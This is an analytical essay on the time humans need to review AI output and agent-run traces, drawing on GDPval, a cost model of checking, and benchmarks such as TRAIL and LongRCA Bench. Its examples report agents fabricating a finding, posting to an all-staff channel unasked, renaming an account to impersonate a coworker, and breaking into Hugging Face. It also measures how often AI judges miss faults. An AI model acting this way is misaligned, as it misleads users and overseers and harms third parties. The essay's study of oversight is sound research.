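An overall ratio of 0.27 doesn't mean that review takes 27% of the completion time for every task. Suppose that review time follows R = a × H^b, where b now describes how review time grows with completion time instead of the length of the output. The averages provide a single point, 404 and 109 minutes, and a curve with any exponent can pass through it. The table shows three of them for the shortest, median and longest tasks in OpenAI's table. (Strictly, the average of a curve isn't the curve at the average, so the figures are only illustrations.)

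| Completion time | Review time if b = 0 | Review time if b = 0.5 | Review time if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 109 min | 30 min | 8 min |
| 5 h | 109 min | 94 min | 81 min |
| 100 h | 109 min | 7 h | 27 h |

If b is 0, reviewing a half-hour task takes more than three times as long as doing it, and a professional should use AI only for long tasks. If b is 1, reviewing the longest task takes 27 hours. The three curves give similar review times for the median task, so an average over mostly medium-sized tasks is weak evidence for which curve is right.

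OpenAI must have the data to estimate b, since its software logged the grading time for each task and it also has each task's completion time. Patwardhan and colleagues publish win rates by task length, but not review times.

For each task an expert did without AI, Zeinali and colleagues have separate times for reading the request, using the source files, doing the work and verifying it, but the paper doesn't report them. If the researchers include these times in the task-level data they plan to release, anyone could check whether verification takes a larger or smaller share of the time on longer tasks.

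That would still not measure how long it takes to review AI output, because these experts, like the developers in Kemerer and Paulk's data, were checking their own work. The records of experts who used AI may be more useful, since they separate the expert's active time from waiting time for each exchange with the model. Active time also includes writing requests and making corrections, so someone would have to read the transcripts to find out how much of it was review.

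### How long a check is worth

GDPval's formula assumes that review time is fixed and that reviewers always make the right decision. In practice, reviewers can choose how long to spend, and they miss more errors when they spend less time. Lijo's model calculates the review time that minimizes total cost, including the cost of missed errors.

The model has these quantities:

- V is the time she spends checking a draft.
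- q is the probability that the draft contains a defect.
- κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a defect if there is one.
- R is the time it takes to repair a defect she finds. In GDPval's formula, R was review time.
- c is the cost of a defect she misses, in minutes of someone's work later on.

The chance of finding an existing defect within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). With κ at 5 minutes, she finds 63% of defects in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15. Each further minute finds fewer than the one before. She should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of expected later work, that is, when

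(q(c − R)/κ) × e^(−V/κ) = 1.

Solving for V gives

V = κ ln(q/q†), with q† = κ/(c − R).

The threshold q† is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed defect counts as 600 minutes lost. The threshold is then 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

| Error rate q | Checking time V | Share of defects found | Drafts with a missed defect |
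|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 50 s | 15% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12 min 20 s | 92% | 0.85% |
| 30% | 17 min 50 s | 97% | 0.85% |

An error rate of 10% therefore warrants about 12 minutes of checking, while an error rate of 1% warrants less than a minute. The last column shows that the same share of drafts goes out with a defect at any error rate above the threshold. In that range, a better model lets the reviewer check less, which saves time but doesn't reduce the share of defective drafts that go out.

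An employer who records review time but not errors would reward a reviewer who trusts the model too much, because she appears more productive. If the true error rate is 10% but she believes it is 1%, she checks each draft for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes and makes fewer repairs, saving about 12 minutes per draft. But 8.5% of her drafts then contain a missed defect, and others lose about 46 minutes per draft on average to the extra errors, so the net loss is 33.5 minutes. If she instead believes the error rate is ten times what it really is, she wastes only 7 minutes.

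Nobody knows a model's true error rate on a new kind of work, so people have to estimate it from checked drafts. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 defect-free drafts in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%.

### What the model assumes

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one defect that matters, that the chance of finding it follows the exponential curve above, and that a repaired draft is sound. Lijo also assumes that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check, and that she minimises total expected time based on what she believes about the error rate. With other detection curves, checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, but trusting the model too much still never makes a reviewer check more. Lijo does not account for false alarms.

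The detection curve implies that a reviewer will find any defect if she looks long enough. This seems unrealistic, since even specialists who knew a research report contained planted errors missed many of them. Suppose she would never notice 30% of defects. With an error rate of 10% and the other figures from the example, she should check for 10 minutes 30 seconds, and 3.85% of drafts would go out with a defect instead of 0.85%. A better model would then reduce the number of missed defects, because its drafts would contain fewer of the ones she can't see. Lijo's claim that better models save time without improving quality therefore depends on reviewers being able to find every defect.

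The formula doesn't include the draft's length, but length probably affects both κ and q. If a draft is ten times as long and has the same density of errors, finding a particular defect might take 50 minutes instead of 5, and the chance of at least one defect would rise from 10% to 65%. The recommended checking time would rise from 12 minutes to 102, a length exponent of about 0.92. This extension is rough because the model allows only one defect, and a long draft often has several.

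No one seems to have measured κ for professional work, so the formula can't show whether GDPval's 109 minutes of review were too many or too few. A 109-minute review would find 95% of defects if κ were 36 minutes, but only 63% if κ were 109 minutes.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model in an experiment with AI systems as reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs with nine financial figures from three companies' quarterly reports. Some briefs contained one wrong figure. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' statements, and nine lookups were enough to check everything. In its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as ten hours.

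When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. This roughly fits the model's assumption of diminishing returns, though each figure comes from only 25 briefs.

When the reviewer could choose, it checked more on average as the stated error rate rose. Under the formula, checking should increase gradually, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer looked up either nothing or all nine lines. It switched between error rates of 2% and 5%, near the 4.5% at which the time for nine lookups (27 minutes) equals the expected loss from not checking. The reviewer seems to have done the arithmetic in its instructions and compared a full check with none.

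The prediction about excessive trust held up better. In 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30%, the reviewer missed no errors when Lijo gave it the correct rate. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference.

Lijo notes that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It used one reviewer model on one kind of task, with the costs written into the model's instructions. People rarely know what a missed error will cost, and they get tired or bored. To test the formula on people, researchers would have to plant errors, time the reviews and tell the reviewers the true error rate.

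## Reading the records of agent runs

GDPval's graders saw only finished products. An *agent run* is one attempt at a task by an AI agent that works through many steps with tools. Besides the product, the run leaves a *trace*, a record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. The trace may be far longer than the product, so a reviewer has to decide how much of it to read, if any.

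### What the result doesn't show

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to look for anomalies in the water flow of an industrial chiller. The final answer was that there were anomalies in the week in question. But the four-step trace shows that the anomaly detector returned nothing and that the agent writing the summary invented the finding. A reader can discover this by noticing one empty field in the trace, but would have to repeat the analysis if they had only the answer.

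An agent can also deliver what the user wanted and do harm along the way. In *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) describe a recording of office work in which the agent posted a status update to a channel for the whole staff, although the instruction didn't ask for that. They also tested how well a language model could tell successes from failures when it saw only the instruction and the last screenshot. Its accuracy, averaged over successes and failures, was 49%, no better than guessing. The failures in this test are meant to look like successes, so the last screenshot is probably more informative about ordinary failures.

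Judging an agent's result isn't always quicker than reading the record of its run. PaperBench grades attempts to replicate research papers using a hierarchical rubric that divides broad requirements into smaller ones. The grading time depends on the number of requirements, not the number of steps the agent took. As a hypothetical example, if a rubric had 300 requirements and each took two minutes to grade, grading would take ten hours whether the run had 50 steps or 5,000.

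A reviewer who reads the trace may only want to know whether something went wrong, and can then stop at the first serious fault. If she wants to repair the agent, she has to find where the failure began. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a 223-step travel-planning run with a budget of $1,200. From step 73, the agent in charge of accommodation recorded nightly prices as two-night totals, including $317 for the apartment it later chose. Later steps approved the budget, and one corrected a different arithmetic error but left the apartment's cost unchanged. The flights cost $596 and two nights in the apartment cost $634, so the trip came to $1,230 before food, which was already over budget.

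The final itinerary appears at step 220 and doesn't include the apartment's price. A reviewer who suspects a problem with the budget has to go back 147 steps to find the cause. She also has to know from outside the trace that the benchmark's prices are per night, because the search result doesn't give a unit.

### Minutes per trace

Several research teams have reported how long people take to read traces, usually because they needed labelled examples for testing AI judges.

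In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four people with experience in software engineering and debugging marked every error in 148 traces. Most of the traces came from GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, and the rest came from bug fixes in SWE-bench. Annotators recorded each error's step, type, evidence, description and severity, and rated the whole run for qualities such as reliability and security. This took 30 minutes for a GAIA trace and 40 for a SWE-bench trace. Machine-learning researchers then verified the labels in four rounds of 20 minutes, bringing the total per trace to 110 minutes for GAIA and 120 for SWE-bench. Nobody checked the agents' claims against outside sources, which would have taken longer.

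In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three data scientists, each with over ten years of experience, had an easier task. AI judges had already flagged suspicious steps and explained what was wrong with them, so the data scientists only had to decide whether each flag was right. They needed about 20 minutes for a customer-service conversation and 30 for a data-analysis task.

Reviewers took 8 to 12 minutes to evaluate each of the industrial traces that Badave and colleagues studied. They recorded whether the trace contained a hallucination, noted the type and location of any they found, and gave a reason. The team defines a hallucination broadly, as any claim or action that the evidence, the task or the agent's role doesn't support.

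For *LongRCA Bench*, 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science read failed runs and named the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error began. They typically took 30 to 40 minutes, with AI-written summaries to help them navigate the runs.

| Material | Time per trace | Length in steps | Task | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues, GAIA | 30 min | 8 or 21 | Mark every error and rate the run | 3 min 37 s or 1 min 25 s |
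| Deshpande and colleagues, SWE-bench | 40 min | 33 or 15 | Mark every error and rate the run | 1 min 14 s or 2 min 42 s |
| Pisupati and colleagues, customer service | 20 min | – | Check an AI judge's flags | – |
| Pisupati and colleagues, data analysis | 30 min | – | Check an AI judge's flags | – |
| Badave and colleagues, industrial tasks | 8 to 12 min | – | Find, classify and locate hallucinations | – |
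| Zhang and colleagues, failed runs | 30 to 40 min | 156 | Name the agent and step at fault | 12 to 15 s |
| Lù and colleagues, all reviews | 3 h 9 min | 121 (median) | Check a recording and its instructions | 1 min 34 s |
| Lù and colleagues, one pass | 15 min | 121 (median) | Confirm and classify a mismatch | 7 s |

The times per step are not comparable between studies, because the studies define a step differently. Lù and colleagues count a single click or text entry with a screenshot, while Deshpande and colleagues count a call to a model or tool, which can produce pages of text. Comparisons are safest between rows from the same study, where the reviewers and the task were the same. Across studies, the times for *TRAIL* and *LongRCA Bench* are the most comparable, since in both one person searched a whole run for errors, although the *TRAIL* reviewers had to list all the errors and the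 *LongRCA Bench* reviewers only had to find the decisive one.

*TRAIL* has two entries for length because its figures conflict. Its dataset statistics give an average of 8 steps for GAIA traces and 33 for SWE-bench traces. But its account of the verification gives 697 steps in 33 GAIA traces and 444 in 30 SWE-bench traces, or 21 and 15 per trace. The two sets of figures can't both be right if they count the same thing, because the 31 SWE-bench traces had 1,010 steps in total, and the one left out of the verification would need to have 566. Perhaps the second count leaves out some kinds of step. Whether GAIA or SWE-bench traces took longer per step depends on which figures are used.

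The length in tokens is less ambiguous but hard to interpret. GAIA traces averaged 287,000 tokens and SWE-bench traces 617,000. At the usual three words per four tokens, an average reader would need 15 hours for a GAIA trace and 32 hours for a SWE-bench trace. The annotators took 30 and 40 minutes, so they can't have read everything. They may not have missed much, because the record of each model call usually includes the earlier conversation, so the same text appears many times. Fitting the formula for review time to these two averages gives a length exponent of about 0.4, but this may also reflect other differences between web research and bug fixing.

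### Reading a run compared with doing the task

Pisupati and colleagues, citing *TRAIL*, say that people need about two hours to annotate a SWE-bench trace. They say an experienced engineer needs about one hour to complete a SWE-bench task, which would give a review ratio of 2.

The two hours combine the time of an annotator and four rounds of verification. One person's 40 minutes, divided by the hour an engineer is expected to need, give a ratio of 0.67. Even that is probably too high for ordinary review, because someone deciding whether to accept a bug fix doesn't need to catalogue all the agent's mistakes. She can read the changed code and consult the trace only if something looks odd. The engineer's hour is also an estimate, and METR's contractors often took longer than expected on tasks from the same benchmark. A longer time for the engineer would lower the ratio further.

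The extra 80 minutes of verification in *TRAIL* changed the labels on about 5% of steps. Deshpande and colleagues see this as a sign of high agreement between annotators. However, the verifiers were reviewing existing labels, which people tend to leave alone. There was also little to change, since only 29% of steps contained an error. If every change concerned a step with an error, the verifiers corrected the labels on nearly a fifth of those steps.

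### Three hours of review for a twelve-minute recording

The longest time in the table is for recordings of people. To test whether AI judges can tell a successful run from one that only looks successful, Lù and colleagues asked annotators to write pairs of almost identical instructions and record themselves carrying out both. Matching a recording with the other instruction in its pair then produces a run that is competent but does the wrong task.

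The 850 recordings last 166 hours, an average of just under 12 minutes each. The company that supplied the annotators reported that each recording took 4.00 hours to design and make and 3.15 hours to review. The review time included 1.70 hours for a first pass, 0.25 hours for classifying mistakes and 1.20 hours for a second-stage review. Reviewing a recording therefore took about 16 times as long as playing it.

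These look like contract rates, since each is a round number of hours multiplied by 850, and they have the same weaknesses as vendor invoices. The total of 6,077.5 hours was about three times the original estimate of 1,960. Lù and colleagues attribute the excess to extra review passes, but designing and making the recordings took 3,400 hours on its own, so extra review can't be the only cause.

Some of the 3.15 hours probably went into improving the instructions and returning faulty work, which someone reviewing an agent's run wouldn't have to do. Reviewers also had to consider each recording with two instructions, so the review time averages about 95 minutes for each of the 1,700 combinations of recording and instruction.

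The pass of 0.25 hours (15 minutes) is closer to an ordinary check, and took a little longer than watching the recording once. Reviewers looked at each recording paired with the wrong instruction, confirmed that the pair failed and classified the mistake. They confirmed all 850 mismatches, but they knew that the pairs were supposed to fail. They could also compare the two instructions to see what difference to look for, which a reviewer of a real run can't do because there is only one instruction.

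Confirming success was much harder. The person who made each recording was trying to follow its instruction, yet the reviewers and arbitrators could confirm only 523 of the 850 as successes. They excluded the other 327, or 38%, because they couldn't resolve their doubts. Some of these recordings may have been successful. Lù and colleagues didn't have multiple reviewers judge the same recording independently, so we can't tell how consistent the decisions were.

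### Do two readers find the same step?

*LongRCA Bench* does provide such a comparison. For 294 of its traces, at least two people worked independently, which gives 310 pairs of annotations.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same agent at fault | 66.1% |
| Same step | 40.3% |
| At most 5 steps apart | 50.3% |
| More than 20 steps apart | 38.1% |

Agreement of 40.3% is far better than chance, since steps picked at random from a 156-step trace would almost never match. It is still low for people who had spent over half an hour on a trace. Near misses explain little of the disagreement. When both annotators blamed the same agent, they chose the same step 59% of the time. When they blamed different agents, the steps they chose were typically 42 apart, so they seem to have had different explanations of the failure.

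We can estimate how often a single annotator is right from how often two agree. Suppose each trace has one correct step, annotators work independently, and two wrong answers never coincide. If each annotator is right with probability p, two agree with probability p². Agreement on the step was 40.3%, so p = √0.403, or about 63%. The estimate is lower if annotators sometimes choose the same wrong step because it looks plausible. In a trial phase with 100 other traces, agreement was only 24.7%, which corresponds to p of about 50%. Practice may have helped, though the traces could also have differed in difficulty.

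More reliable annotation takes longer. Zhang and colleagues had two experts settle disagreements by going back to the original records. They don't report how long this took, but assume each expert needed 35 minutes per disputed trace, as long as a typical annotator. Two annotations would then take 70 minutes, and settling disputes, which affected 60% of traces, would add 42 minutes on average, for a total of 112 minutes per trace. *TRAIL* spent about as long with its four rounds of verification. In practice, most traces in *LongRCA Bench* had only one annotation before the final quality check, which removed 60 of 1,200 traces, some of them because the cause remained ambiguous.

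More reading time might not settle every dispute about where a failure began, because people can define the beginning differently. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude read 95 failed runs in full. People had already marked a decisive step in 88 of them, and Claude placed the origin earlier in 37 of those. The two labels can both be right, because the people were looking for the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, while Claude was instructed to find the earliest fault that led to it. In the travel example, someone might blame the agent that misread the price or the later one that approved the budget without checking it. Which answer is more useful depends on whether a team wants to prevent misreadings or improve its checks.

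Reviewers who only read a record can also miss causes that a simple text search would find. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 runs by one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these 26 runs, the human labeler blamed a different agent. That agent may also have made a mistake, but a label that covers only bad decisions omits the crash that ended the run. Searching for known error messages takes a reviewer almost no time, so it makes sense to do it before reading.

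Wang and colleagues also excluded seven traces of more than 200,000 characters, reasoning that nobody reads traces that long in one pass. At six characters a word, including spaces, 200,000 characters is about 33,000 words, or two hours and 20 minutes of reading. Other teams may apply similar limits, which would make published averages a poor guide to the longest runs.

### Letting a model read first

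In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs of web-search agents. The average record had 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, which would take an average reader 3 hours 25 minutes to read. Reading all the records would have taken about 4,250 hours, or more than six months of full-time work for each of the four annotators.

An AI assistant first read each trace, proposed regions where the critical error might be and explained why. An annotator then accepted, corrected or discarded the proposals before deciding on the final label. If the assistant proposed three regions of three messages each, reading those nine of the 73 messages would take about 25 minutes and save three hours per trace. The annotator would need some of the saved time to understand the context and to look elsewhere when the proposals are wrong.

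A reviewer can also save time by skipping the tool outputs, which make up about three quarters of the tokens. The agent's own reasoning takes only 48 minutes to read. But she would then miss any output that the agent misread or ignored. In the chiller example, she would see a confident summary but not the empty field.

The assistant's proposals carry a similar risk, since an annotator who looks only at the proposed regions will miss any errors elsewhere. The results of Badave and colleagues give an idea of the size of the problem, because people in that study read every trace, including those the AI judge had not flagged.

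| | People found a hallucination | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge flagged the trace | 141 | 36 |
| AI judge did not flag the trace | 12 | 35 |

If people had read only the 177 flagged traces, they would have saved 21% of their time and missed 12 of the 153 faulty runs, or 8%. That may be acceptable for routine work, but a reviewer who assumed that unflagged runs had no faults would have been wrong for about a quarter of them.

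The judge was much worse at identifying the type of error. Among the traces that both the judge and people considered faulty, it missed 15 of the 19 that contained a logical error, such as a conclusion that didn't follow from its premises. It also missed 10 of the 13 in which an agent referred to something that didn't exist or had never happened. Finding these errors requires comparing distant steps, which is also hard for a hurried reader. Reviewers who know that the judge has found an obvious error may stop looking for subtler ones.

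The true miss rates could be higher. Badave and colleagues describe the human review as blind, but their protocol says that each reviewer's file included the judge's verdict, which the reviewer was supposed to ignore at first. A verdict on the same page is hard to ignore, and if it influenced some reviewers, they agreed with the judge more often than they would have alone. Even so, agreement between reviewers and the judge was only moderate (Cohen's κ of 0.46), and this figure doesn't show whether two people would agree with each other.

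*Counsel* had people review only traces with at least one flag, to save annotators' time. Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that this favours precision (how many flags are right) over recall (how many errors the judges find). The strongest judge flagged the right place about 88% of the time and gave a sound explanation about 65% of the time. The annotators agreed well, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.78 on 15 traces. This doesn't contradict the poor agreement in *LongRCA Bench*, because it is easier to agree on whether a highlighted step is wrong than to pick the same step out of 156.

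Pre-screening may also shift where people find errors. Liang and colleagues report that 46% of critical errors were in the last third of the trace. They note that a failure's later symptoms are easier to see, so a single reading tends to settle on too late a step. Badave and colleagues noticed that their judge was better at finding hallucinations in later steps. If the pre-screening assistant had the same weakness, some of the late errors may be symptoms of earlier ones. Wang and colleagues placed the typical origin of a failure much earlier, 18% of the way through the run, but they studied other agents and defined the origin differently. To test whether pre-screening had this effect, people could label a random subset of the same traces without the assistant's suggestions.

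Current AI judges are not accurate enough for a reviewer to read only the step the judge picks. The best system that Liang and colleagues tested, which used GPT-5.5, chose a step within the annotators' accepted range in 59% of cases. The annotators had seen an AI assistant's proposals, so this figure could be too high. In *LongRCA Bench*, where annotators saw AI summaries but no suggested causes, the best system picked the exact step in 31.5% of a sample of 200 traces. People matched each other only 40.3% of the time, so some of the system's apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings. Newer models may do better.

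Judging only whether a run succeeded is easier for models, and it is cheap. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.40 per recording in the tests by Lù and colleagues, while Deshpande and colleagues paid their annotators $12.66 per trace for a more detailed job. On the harder recordings, GPT-5.5 recognised 90% of the failures but only 72% of the successes. If people then read only the runs it had rejected, they would recover most of the successes it had wrongly rejected but never see the failures it had approved.

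A reviewer can estimate how often the model misses the critical error by reading some traces in full. Suppose she reads every tenth trace in full, which takes 3 hours 25 minutes, and only the proposed regions of the rest, which takes 25 minutes per trace. She then averages 43 minutes per trace, about a fifth of the time needed to read every trace in full. With 1,243 traces, she would read 124 in full. If the model misses the critical error in 20% of those, she can estimate its miss rate to within about 7 percentage points. She then knows how far to trust the model's other labels, but not which of them are wrong.

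She can also use fixed rules to decide what to read. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer looking for harm could start with the actions that change accounts, files or messages and skip most of the rest. The rule wouldn't help with the chiller or the travel budget, where the fault was an agent's false belief.

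### 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages

All these studies treat each run as a separate record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation, published in August, covered about 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

If a person needed one minute for each item, reading all of them would take about 1,170 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work. A team of ten would need about three weeks. An average reader covers 238 words in a minute, so one minute may be more than a short message needs and far too little for a file of code. The estimate leaves out the agents' own traces. At 30 to 40 minutes each, as in *LongRCA Bench*, 1,200 traces would take another 600 to 800 hours.

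How much of this someone has to read depends on what she wants to find out. To estimate what share of the agents took part in the attack, she could read the traces of 100 agents chosen at random. That would take 50 to 67 hours and give an answer to within about 10 percentage points. If she wants to know which agent first proposed the attack, the same sample has only an 8% chance of including that agent. She would have to search the messages by date and keyword, or have a model look for candidates, and then read the conversation around each candidate, because a message such as "I'll try that" can't be understood without the one before it.
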